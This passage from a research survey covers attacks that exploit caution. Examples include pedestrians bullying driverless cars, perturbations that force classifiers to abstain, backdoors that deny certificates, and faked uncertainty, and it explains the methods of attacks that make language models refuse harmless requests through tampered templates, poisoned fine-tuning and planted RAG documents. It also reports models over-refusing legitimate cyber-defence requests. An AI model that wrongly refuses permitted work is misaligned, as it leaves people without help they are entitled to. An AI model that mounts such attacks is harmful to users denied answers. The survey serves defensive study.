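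Suppose a system has two types of alert, each with 100 false alerts a day, and the defender can investigate only 100 alerts a day. If the defender always starts with type A, an attacker who triggers only type B is never caught. If the defender tosses a coin each day to decide which type to investigate first, either attack has about a 50 percent chance of detection. Laszka and colleagues look for the best way to randomize the order. They prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their approximate method came close to the optimum on records from a hospital in Tennessee, where three departments alone produced about 20,000 false alerts in a working day.

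*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) extends the game to several attackers, some of whom the risk of detection may deter altogether. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) uses a game that runs over many periods, in which the attacker can see which alerts are still waiting. It tests the approach on an intrusion detector that raises about 92,000 false alerts per half-hour, of which the defender can investigate around a thousand. Following the detector's built-in severity ranking did worst, which suggests that such a ranking can be a poor guide when the attacker knows it. Dividing the effort equally among alert types did much better, and a policy trained against a simulated attacker had half the loss of equal division.

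In all of these alert-prioritisation games, however, the false alerts come from ordinary activity and follow a known distribution. The attacker tries to hide among them and can't add harmless decoys. If hospital staff can investigate only 2,000 of 20,000 alerts and choose them at random, each alert has a 10 percent chance of being examined. An attacker who adds 20,000 decoys cuts this to 5 percent, and one who adds 180,000 cuts it to 1 percent. A script could produce that many far more easily than a person could by hand.

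### Machines that always yield

The models so far take the adversary's rate of triggering as given. Game theorists have also asked why ordinary people would trigger a machine's caution. The best-studied case is a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. He bases his argument on the game of chicken, in which two players head towards each other and each wants the other to give way. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, pedestrians in his model yield to human drivers but walk out in front of driverless cars, because they know the cars won't be drunk or distracted and will obey the law.

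The pedestrian's decision depends on the same kind of threshold as the taxi's, and a safer car makes stepping out more attractive. If waiting takes ten seconds and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds, stepping out is the better choice whenever the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000.

According to a UC Santa Cruz summary, Millard-Ball expects this to help create neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, while slower journeys may put people off driverless cars. The argument requires pedestrians to recognise a driverless car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes his point that in mixed traffic, uncertainty about who is driving may keep them cautious. This is weak protection for robotaxis with conspicuous roof sensors.

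There is some evidence that people take advantage of cautious vehicles. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of driverless minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people had learned that the buses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them. Some pedestrians did it for fun, and the commuters on board arrived late as a result.

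Evidence from ordinary traffic is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used road data recorded by Waymo's cars to compare 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in front of other cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo and 9.57 metres for other cars, and most of the difference remained at similar speeds.

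The drivers may have been exploiting the Waymo's caution, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably, so a smaller gap is safe. Alhuraish and colleagues can't observe intent, and they note that the Waymo leaves more room in front, which may invite short gaps. They interpret the higher speed of drivers cutting in front of the Waymo as a sign that these drivers expected it to give way. But a faster car pulls away from the one behind, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Gaps under five metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1 percent against 14.4 percent. I think this is good evidence that drivers treat the Waymo differently, but weak evidence that they exploit its caution.

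### Threats and punishment

If pedestrians can exploit a car that always yields, the car could instead yield almost always. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, study this in a game called sequential chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point on a grid, and at each turn both choose to move one square or two. Both lose time if they arrive late, but a collision is much worse for both. In the optimal solution, each player becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but some chance remains that neither will, because a pedestrian who was certain the car would yield would never need to.

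In the example with a ten-second wait, a car would need to drive on only slightly more often than once in 100,000 encounters to make waiting the pedestrian's better choice. But in a city with a million encounters a day, cars would drive on about ten times a day and could hit any pedestrian who had misjudged the odds. A regulator would be very unlikely to allow this. Camara and colleagues suggest replacing the threat of collision with smaller penalties, such as a blast of the horn or a jet of water.

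In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the sequential chicken model with 27 people, each of whom crossed a real vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres a second, participants had to take very small steps, and a person on board could cut the power. Participants were more likely to yield as they and the vehicle got closer, much as the model predicts. However, the best fit implied that they considered a collision only as bad as losing three seconds. They may have been reacting to the discomfort of a near miss, or may have trusted the person on board to stop the vehicle.

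The operator had to stop the vehicle three times in 540 crossings. The participants involved in those stops said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three is a small number, but the stops are a direct example of people pushing harder because they know a machine will stop. The experiment had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much the threat of not yielding reduced exploitation.

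*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways a self-driving car could respond to people who took its turn. In an online game, a participant and the car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the participant earned more for crossing quickly. In both groups, the car backed off whenever the participant drove onto the bridge out of turn. In the non-control group, it also blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds in the next round, which cut the participant's reward to two cents or less.

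About 15 percent of participants never bullied the car. Among those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the punishment group. The punishing car also sounded its horn, so the experiment doesn't separate the horn's effect from the delay's.

This punishment works because the car meets the same person again in the next round. On a street, the next person is usually a stranger, so a car that blocked the road in retaliation would mostly punish people who had done nothing. The approach also assumes that the person wants to get past, as an impatient driver does, whereas a saboteur wants the car to be slow and obstructive.

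## Laboratory attacks on classifiers that may abstain

An attacker who has a copy of an image classifier can calculate an input that makes it unsure enough to abstain. Most of the experiments use small photographs and give the attacker full access to the model, so their results apply to conditions that favour the attacker.

### How a small change forces an abstention

An image classifier gives each possible class a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A selective classifier, which may abstain, usually treats the largest probability as its confidence and answers only if that probability reaches a threshold. The simplest out-of-distribution detectors use the same probability, assuming that models are less confident about unfamiliar images. Others measure how evenly the probabilities are spread, or how far the image lies from the training data.

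Suppose a classifier scores ten classes, and the correct class leads each of the others by 6 points. Softmax gives it a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or 98 percent. If the threshold is 90 percent, an attacker only has to cut the lead below 4.4 to make the classifier abstain. To change the answer, the attacker must cut the lead to zero, and to get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must give a wrong class a lead of 4.4.

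If a classifier's confidence threshold is above 50 percent, an attacker who can make it accept a wrong answer can make it abstain with a smaller change. As the attacker gradually blends an image that the classifier gets right into an altered version that it confidently gets wrong, the right class's probability falls through 50 percent. At that point no class reaches the threshold, so the classifier abstains, and the blended image is closer to the original than the altered version is.

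The standard way to find such a change is to calculate which direction to shift each pixel to make the model less certain, shift all the pixels slightly that way, and repeat. Researchers usually cap the shift at 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value, which is hard for a person to see. The shifts work because their effects add up across many values, and even a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values.

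Early research on out-of-distribution detectors mostly studied the reverse attack, an integrity attack that disguises an unfamiliar image as a familiar one. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested detectors that caught close to 85 percent of unfamiliar images, and found that small changes to the images could let up to 99.8 percent of them evade detection. Defences concentrated on this kind of attack for several years.

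### When abstaining counts as success

Researchers also overlooked forced abstentions because their scoring rules did not count them as errors. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) proposed judging a classifier by two error rates. Natural error is the share of ordinary images that it gets wrong or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share that an attacker can alter so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Abstaining on an altered image does not count as an error, because a car that is unsure about an object can stop or ask a person to take over, which is much better than being wrong.

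Under this rule, a classifier would get a perfect score if it classified every unaltered image correctly and abstained on every altered one, however small the change. Anyone able to alter the images could then make it abstain on all of them.

The rule also hides harm in less extreme cases. Laidlaw and Feizi analyse a classifier that abstains on any image within a distance *g* of its decision boundary, where its answer would change. Let F(*r*) be the share of images that it would get wrong without an attack or that lie within *r* of the boundary, and suppose an attacker can move an image by up to 8 units. Without abstention, the attacker can cause errors on a share F(8) of images. With *g* = 3, the adversarial error falls to at most F(5), while the natural error rises from F(0) to F(3). But the attacker can now also push images into the abstention zone, which starts 3 units before the boundary.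 This raises the share of images on which the attacker can prevent a correct answer from F(8) to F(11), and neither error includes this increase.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that widening the abstention zone always lowers adversarial error and raises natural error, however the zone is chosen. Their trade-off is between these two errors, so it shows the downside of caution only when nobody is exploiting it. The limit on false rejections that Goldwasser and colleagues proved also leaves out attackers who trigger abstentions on purpose.

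*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) still counts rejections caused by attacks as a reduction in risk. It trains a classifier so that attacks make it more uncertain about images, which leads it to reject more of them. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats much the same behaviour as a fault, because detectors that flag altered but familiar images raise needless alarms. They disagree because the first focuses on wrong answers and the second on false alarms.

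### Charging for forced rejections

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) penalize a classifier for rejecting altered images. The penalty depends on *r*, the size of the alteration, and on ε, the largest alteration the attacker may make. The paper tests two versions of the penalty.

- The step loss is 1 if *r* ≤ α₀ε and 0 otherwise, where α₀ is a fraction that the evaluator chooses.
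- The ramp loss is (1 − *r*/ε)^*t*, which falls smoothly from 1 for an untouched image to 0 for the largest permitted change.

The attacker then picks whichever outcome is worse for the classifier. An image's loss is 1 if some permitted change produces an accepted wrong answer. Otherwise it is the rejection loss for the smallest change that gets the image rejected. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images.

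Suppose ε is 8 and there are ten images. The attacker can get a wrong answer accepted on one, three images rejected with a change of size 2, and the other six rejected with a change of size 6. If rejections count as zero, the loss is 0.1. Under the ramp loss with *t* = 1, each of the three counts as 0.75 and each of the six as 0.25, so the loss is (1 + 2.25 + 1.5)/10, or 0.475. A step loss with α₀ = 0.5 counts the three as full errors and the six as zero, giving 0.4.

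The choice of loss made a large difference to the results for CCAT, an existing method that combines training on attacked images with a confidence threshold. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82 percent of untouched images and looked robust by the older measure. But Chen and colleagues could make it reject 99.30 percent of the test images by changing pixel values by at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In a test that allowed changes of up to 0.3, CCAT's total robust loss was 0.168 when only rejections of untouched images counted. The loss rose to 0.926 when rejections of images changed by up to 0.015 also counted, and to 1.000 when that limit was 0.03.

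Chen and colleagues' own method rejects an image if the predicted class changes within a small neighbourhood of it. Its loss stayed at about 0.04 under the same three rejection penalties, so a classifier can have an abstain option without being this easy to shut down. On the harder images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the loss was about 0.43. This loss hardly changed with the rejection penalty, so wrong answers probably account for most of it.

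The declining charge suits judging whether a classifier should have handled an image, since a heavily altered image may be impossible to classify. It is less suitable for measuring denial of service, because a passenger in a stopped car loses the same time whether the attacker altered the camera image slightly or a lot. For this purpose, the charge should be constant and equal to the harm of an abstention divided by the harm of an error. If this ratio is one in ten thousand, the charge adds almost nothing to the average, which is close to Laidlaw and Feizi's assumption. However, the average assumes one attempt per image, and an attacker who can stop a car once can usually do it again.

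### Familiar images made to look unfamiliar

In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) measured attacks in both directions on seven detection methods. The detectors had to accept CIFAR-10 photographs and flag images from six other collections, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. They scored each detector by AUROC, the percentage chance that it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50. A score near zero means the attack has made the detector rate familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones.

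The table gives averages over the six collections for five of the methods.

| Method | Images attacked during training | No attack | Familiar images altered to look unfamiliar | Unfamiliar images altered to look familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ATOM | Unfamiliar only | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 |
| TRADES | Familiar only | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| ALOE | Both | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 |
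| HALO | Both | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 |

ATOM's developers trained it against disguised intruders, and it resists them moderately well. It is almost as weak as an unprotected method against an attacker who wants false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial two-dimensional problem, where training against one kind of attack again gave no real protection against the other.

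A detector's AUROC sets a minimum on its false rejections at a given threshold, though it doesn't give the exact number. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with different classes, and the hardest of the six to distinguish from CIFAR-10. On it, outlier exposure scores 0.37 under attack. If its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar images, it must reject at least 99.6 percent of the altered familiar ones, since otherwise the score would be higher. HALO, the best of these detectors, scores 66.86 under attack, so at the same detection rate it must reject at least 30 percent of the familiar images, compared with at least 12 percent without an attack. When the attacker altered both kinds of image, HALO's score on CIFAR-100 fell to 48.85, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing.

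These attacks spread tiny changes over the whole image, so the attacker needs access to the file or the camera feed. Someone with that access to a car's camera could simply switch it off, so a subtle alteration would mainly help them avoid detection. The attack seems more plausible where images come from other people, as in a shop that lists photographs from many sellers.

### Certificates and their limits

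Some detectors come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the result. The early certificates covered only unfamiliar images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) guarantees that the model stays unconfident in a region around an unfamiliar image, and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) does this with almost no loss of accuracy. These guarantees stop an unfamiliar image from passing as a familiar one, but they don't ensure that the detector will still accept a familiar image after small changes.

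Certificates have also been weak at the usual attack size. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reported that certified methods could not compete at 8/255 with detectors trained on attacked images. One popular technique, randomised smoothing, which *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applied to detectors, averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, gives the certified radius as

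*r* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Here σ is the amount of noise, *p*₁ is a lower bound on the average output for the leading class, *p*₂ is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small photograph by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, more than five times the radius.

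The formula also shows how an attacker can target a certificate. If an attacker's change lowers *p*₁ to 0.6 and raises *p*₂ to 0.4, the model's answer stays the same but the radius shrinks to 0.06. A system that answers only when the radius is at least 0.25 would then abstain, although its answer was still right.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked this kind of system by poisoning its training data. The attacker adds extra images, equal to 1 percent of the original set, that carry a small trigger mark and random labels. The model learns no consistent label for marked images, so no class scores clearly highest and the certifier can't prove that the model's answer is stable. On MNIST digits, with certificates for changes of 0.02, the attack cut the share of marked images with a certificate from 88.3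 to 15.6 percent for a normally trained model.

An attacker who supplies the finished model can do more. Even for a model trained to be certifiable, the share of images that received a certificate fell from 97.2 to 14.6 percent when they were marked. The share for unmarked images was still 97.1 percent, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary images would see nothing wrong. If people review every image without a certificate, they would expect to review 290 out of 10,000 images, but would get 8,540 if the attacker could mark them all.

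Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an image, so the abstention rate determines almost all of the time spent on classification. One of their hypothetical examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware. An attacker hides the trigger in a code library that many apps use, and the store's reviewers have to check large numbers of harmless apps by hand. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing defences against hidden triggers to this attack, but these had little or no effect. The certificates remain valid because the attack never makes the system certify a wrong claim.

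### Sending cases to the wrong expert

Some systems choose which of several experts, human or model, should handle each case. In this approach, called learning to defer, a component called the rejector estimates which expert will do best on each input. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked only the rejector and left the experts' judgements unchanged.

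The main test used CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts, each reliable on its own categories. The third covered only a few categories, and the attacker knew this. Without an attack, the system was right 72.8 percent of the time. Small changes that sent images to unsuitable experts cut this to 17.2 percent, and changes that sent them to the third expert cut it to 13.4 percent. A rejector trained against such attacks was right 49.8 percent of the time under the first attack and 64.8 percent under the second, but only 67.0 percent without an attack, 5.8 percentage points below the original system.

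Montreuil and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to overload an expert, or might send extra work to a partner who earns a fee for each case. Their experiments measured the quality of the answers, which is a poor guide to whether either attack succeeded. If an attacker sent every scan in a hospital to its best radiologist, each answer might be excellent, but patients might wait weeks for it. To measure this harm, an experiment would have to record how many cases each expert received and how long each case took.

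### Operators who fake uncertainty

A system's operator can also trigger its fallback deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model "uncertain" about them and sends them to a slow, demanding review, where many give up.

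The Mirage attack trains the model normally on everyone outside a targeted group. For the targeted group, it trains the model to give all answers nearly equal probabilities, with a slightly higher one for the right answer. With *C* classes, the right one gets ε + (1 − ε)/*C* and each of the others gets (1 − ε)/*C*, where ε is the extra probability given to the right answer. In a test that sorted faces into 12 age groups with ε = 0.15, the target was 22 percent for the right age group and 7 percent for each of the others. The model still picks the same answer, but its confidence is so low that any reasonable threshold makes it abstain.

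Rabanser and colleagues aimed this attack at white men in the face test, and accuracy barely changed, from 56.91 to 56.98 percent. In a loan data set, they targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted money for home improvements. Accuracy there went from 91.71 to 91.78 percent, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not detect either attack.

The attack detectably worsens the model's calibration, or how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is about 22 percent confident on a group of faces but right about 62 percent of the time is underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.067 to 0.173 in the face test and from 0.009 to 0.029 in the loan test.

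The proposed defence requires the operator to prove that its model is well calibrated without revealing it. The operator first commits cryptographically to one model. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, to show that this model produced the stated probabilities on an auditor's reference data. The proof sorts the predictions into bands by confidence, and the auditor learns only whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every band. Proving that the model ran correctly would not be enough, because an operator can build false uncertainty into the model itself, as Rabanser and colleagues also show.

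The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per person for the loan model, or about seven minutes for a thousand people. For the face model, it took an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image, so a thousand images would take nearly four days.

The audit can miss the attack if the reference data contains too few members of the targeted group. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often badly calibrated by accident. An operator could also avoid detection by collecting very little data about people it doesn't want to serve. The model would then be less accurate for them, and if its low confidence matched its poor accuracy, it would pass the audit.

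## Laboratory attacks that make language models refuse harmless requests

Developers train chatbot models to decline dangerous requests, and many also run a separate filter, often a smaller language model, that labels each request safe or unsafe. Either the model or the filter can block a harmless request.

The model and the filter usually read much more than the user typed. An application typically inserts the user's words into a template of standing instructions and formatting, and it may add documents it has looked up to help answer. An attacker who can change the template or plant a document can make the combined text look dangerous without changing the user's question.

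### Refusals without an attacker

Models refuse some harmless requests even when nobody is trying to make them refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* tested models on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. These models date from 2024, so the figures are only a rough guide to current models.

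The models refused most often on the tasks where the students most needed help. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

Hacking terms made refusals more likely, but the published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained them and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. A classifier that used the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals fairly well, with an AUROC of 83, where guessing scores 50. A classifier that used only the presence of hacking terms or a claim of authorisation scored 57.

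The evidence that claiming authorisation backfires is weaker than it appears. The models refused half of the requests that combined hacking vocabulary with such a claim, but there were only about ten such requests, judging by the published rates. A more direct test removed the claims from refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer the same request on a second try.

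Vendors' filters make similar mistakes. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered a filter for sexual content.

### Tampering with templates and training data

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how much an attacker could increase the blocking of harmless requests under four threat models, which differ in what the attacker controls. The table gives the share of these requests blocked across several kinds of task. In the first two threat models, the attacker's text came at the end of the request.

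| Threat model | What the attacker must control | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Added text, with a copy of the safeguard | The user's prompt template | Llama Guard 96.3%, Llama Guard 2 97.2%, Llama Guard 3 98.8%, Vicuna 99.9% |
| Added text, with only the ability to send queries | The user's prompt template | Llama Guard 3 85.1%, GPT-3.5 52.7%, GPT-4o 15.5% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | Examples used to adjust the model | GPT-3.5 57.4%, GPT-4o 2.3% |
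| Poisoned fine-tuning with a hidden trigger | Those examples and the user's prompt template | GPT-3.5 77.8%, GPT-4o 12.5% |

One attack makes safeguards reject harmless requests by adding short pieces of text to them. Its targets included the Llama Guard models, which are separate filters, and Vicuna and the GPT models, which refuse because of their own training. To find the added text, the attack starts from an openly harmful request and repeatedly replaces and deletes words, keeping changes that make the text shorter and less obviously harmful while the safeguard still rejects it. The added text averaged about 28 to 42 characters when the attacker had a copy of the safeguard. Another version of the attack, which used poisoned fine-tuning, needed only 10 to 20 examples.

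Later versions of Llama Guard were easier to exploit. Across the seven attack variants that used a copy of the filter, the average blocking rate rose from 75.5 percent for the first version to 93.2 percent for the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers of such filters pay too little attention to false positives. Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 also made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8 percent of requests, but it made GPT-4o block only 0.7 percent. The researchers suggest that better reasoning protects GPT-4o, though they did not test this.

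An attacker needs considerable access to change a template on someone else's computer. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploiting a flaw in the client software or persuading users to adopt a malicious template. Someone who can already rewrite files on the victim's machine could break the program directly, so the main advantage of this attack is that the failures look like ordinary refusals. Publishing a malicious template seems more worrying, because one file could block requests for everyone who adopts it.

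Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences designed for the opposite attack, which sneaks harmful requests past a safeguard. One randomly alters the wording of a request before the safeguard reads it, and the other adds protective text tuned to resist attacks. At best, these cut the attack's success rate to about 40 percent. They also left the safeguards catching fewer than 30 percent of unsafe requests and blocking more than 10 percent of harmless ones when nobody was attacking, which is itself a denial of service.

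An attacker can also exploit a filter by slowing it down instead of making it refuse. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that draws the safety models guarding software agents into long chains of reasoning, which slowed some systems by a factor of up to 148.

### Planting a document

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The system converts the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picks the documents closest to the question (often five), and gives them to the model. The usual prompt instructs the model to answer from these documents and to reply "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. If the collection includes web pages, reviews or customer feedback, an attacker may be able to add a document without breaking into any computer.

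Shafran and colleagues call their version a jamming attack. Their examples of attackers include a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries and an employee who wants to hide complaints. Planting a false answer could serve the same purpose, but someone might check it and find the error. A refusal contains no factual claim to check, and users expect models to decline sometimes.

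The attacker adds one document for each question. Each document begins with its question, which makes the system very likely to retrieve it. The rest starts as meaningless filler, and the attacker changes it word by word, keeping whichever change moves the system's answer closer to a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the system uses, but must know the exact question and be able to query the system and edit the document many times.

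The experiments used six small open models and questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions (based on Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (based on web pages). An attack counted as successful if the system answered the question before the attacker added the document but not afterwards, so abstentions such as "I don't know" counted as well as refusals on safety grounds. Between 28 and 73 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the set-up. The system retrieved more than 97 percent of the planted documents for the questions they targeted and never retrieved them for other questions, so an attacker would need a separate document for each question.

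These documents rarely worked on models other than the one they were tuned on. Documents tuned on one small model succeeded against another small model at most 19 percent of the time, and against larger commercial models at most 13 percent. Tuning directly against the larger models worked a little better, blocking one question in ten on GPT-4o and three in ten on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These last figures are very uncertain because each model was tested on only ten questions.

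Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. Llama 2 7B was the most vulnerable model and had the highest score on a leading trustworthiness benchmark. This is consistent with jamming exploiting reluctance to answer, but the benchmark comparison covers only three models.

### Planting a harmful request

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MutedRAG, which takes much less effort. The attacker plants a document containing an openly harmful request and text that directs the model's attention to it. The model then refuses that request instead of answering the user's question. The attacker never has to query the target system and can use the same harmful request for many questions.

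On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the attack blocked 94.7 percent of the questions that GPT-3.5 could previously answer and 79.3 percent of those GPT-4 could. It did worse on the other two collections, where it blocked about a quarter of GPT-4's answers.

An attacker who knows how the system searches can write documents that each match several similar questions. On HotpotQA, 785 such documents reached 3,724 questions, almost five per document. On Natural Questions, where the questions had less in common, each document reached only about one. The number of questions each document reaches therefore depends partly on how similar the questions are.

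Checking for unnatural text works well against both jamming and MutedRAG. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's wording is according to a language model, and the jamming documents averaged 291, against 16 for genuine ones. MutedRAG's documents also stood out. Rephrasing the user's question reduced jamming to between 2 and 16 percent. When there was no attack, rephrasing made the system lose its answers to 5 to 14 percent of questions, but it gained answers to roughly as many others. Rephrasing did not stop MutedRAG, which blocked 97.1 percent of GPT-3.5's answers with this defence and 94.7 percent without it.

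Defences against prompt injection gave mixed results against jamming. SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the documents it reads, cut the attack's success rate from 25–60 percent to 5–20 percent. StruQ stopped many planted instructions, but a jamming document contains none, and the attack became more successful in eight of nine tests.

### Making a harmless question look restricted

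*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TabooRAG, an attack that plants a document with an invented reason why answering a question would be harmful. The document reads like an ordinary reference or legal text, without strange wording or instructions. If a user asks who somebody is, for example, the document might report a legal order that protects the person's identity, which leads the model to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues classified 84.7 percent of the questions as far from any sensitive topic.

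The attacker never queries the target system. One language model, GPT-5.2, writes a document, and the attacker tests it on a substitute system built around another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The document has to rank near the top of the search results and make the substitute refuse. If it fails, GPT-5.2 is shown the failure and tries again, and it can reuse approaches that worked on similar questions. Once a document passes, the attacker adds it to the target's collection. The method took an average of nine model calls per question, compared with 3,913 for the jamming attack.

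Li, Wang and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three collections (Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA), with one planted document per question. They compared TabooRAG with five earlier attacks, with and without Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens new documents for planted instructions. With this screening, TabooRAG had a mean attack success rate of 62.1 percent. The strongest rivals for each pairing of model and collection averaged 37.1 percent, and all were attacks the researchers had adapted from ones meant to plant false answers.

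Without screening, TabooRAG was the best attack in only 17 of the 27 combinations. On HotpotQA, WDoS, an attack that hides an instruction to refuse inside a safety warning, did better on eight of the nine models and blocked 82 to 99 percent of answers. Screening cut this to 0 to 7 percent, so a simple filter for instructions is worth having even though TabooRAG gets past it.

Against GPT-5.2, TabooRAG blocked 76.3 percent of answers on Natural Questions, 68.5 percent on MS-MARCO and 94.5 percent on HotpotQA, counting only questions that GPT-5.2 answered before the attack. The published figures imply that there were about 108 of these on Natural Questions, 153 on MS-MARCO and 65 on HotpotQA, so the highest rate comes from the smallest sample.

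GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents that later made it refuse. When a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, wrote them instead, the rates on GPT-5.2 fell to 60.2, 56.2 and 69.2 percent. Qwen's documents worked about as well as GPT-5.2's on most of the other models, at least on Natural Questions. GPT-5.2 may therefore be unusually susceptible to its own text, and the lower figures are probably a better guide to what an attacker with a different model could do.

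The models mostly seem to have refused because answering appeared dangerous, not because they lacked information. Li, Wang and colleagues took 212 cases in which the model had replied "I don't know" and removed the template line that prescribes this reply. The model then refused explicitly in 206 of them. In another test, they expanded GPT-5.2's input to include every document known to contain the answer, and the attack still succeeded 77.8 percent of the time on Natural Questions.

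### Why the documents work on other models

The jamming attack finds words that disrupt one particular model, so there is little reason to expect them to work on another. TabooRAG's documents instead contain a claim that any competent reader can understand. Li, Wang and colleagues tuned documents on each of the nine models and tested them on all nine. Success rates ranged from 42.3 to 90.7 percent. Documents tuned on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, blocked 83.3 percent of GPT-5.2's answers.

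They attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that different developers train their models to refuse for similar reasons. To test the idea, they gave all nine models the same questions and the same planted documents, and found that the attack succeeded on the same ones much more often than chance would predict. They also used the results for other developers' models to predict which attacks would succeed on a given model. Given one successful attack and one failure, this method rated the successful one as more likely to succeed about 80 percent of the time.

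The researchers could largely rule out two of the other possible explanations for the overlap. One was search failure, which would make an attack fail on every model at once, but the overlap persisted among questions for which the system had retrieved the planted document. The other was the documents' vocabulary, but a classifier given only the words and word pairs in each question and document could not predict success within a given model and collection.

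Neither check rules out that some documents were more convincing than others. A well-made forgery would persuade most models, whether or not their developers had similar ideas about safety. The researchers examined the internal activity of five open models and found that TabooRAG's documents pushed it towards the pattern associated with refusing harmful requests. This supports the idea that safety training is involved, but it doesn't show that similar training causes the overlap. A stronger test would be to give the same documents to versions of these models without safety training and measure how much of the overlap remained.

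If the cause is similar training, developers could reduce the risk by making their models' refusal rules more varied or more precise. If the models are responding sensibly to a false claim, better rules will help less, because refusing would often be right if the document were true. A careful human assistant might also withhold a name after finding a court order that forbade disclosing it.

### Older attacks fade on newer models

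The results do not show language models becoming steadily easier to block. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for four of the attacks Li, Wang and colleagues compared.

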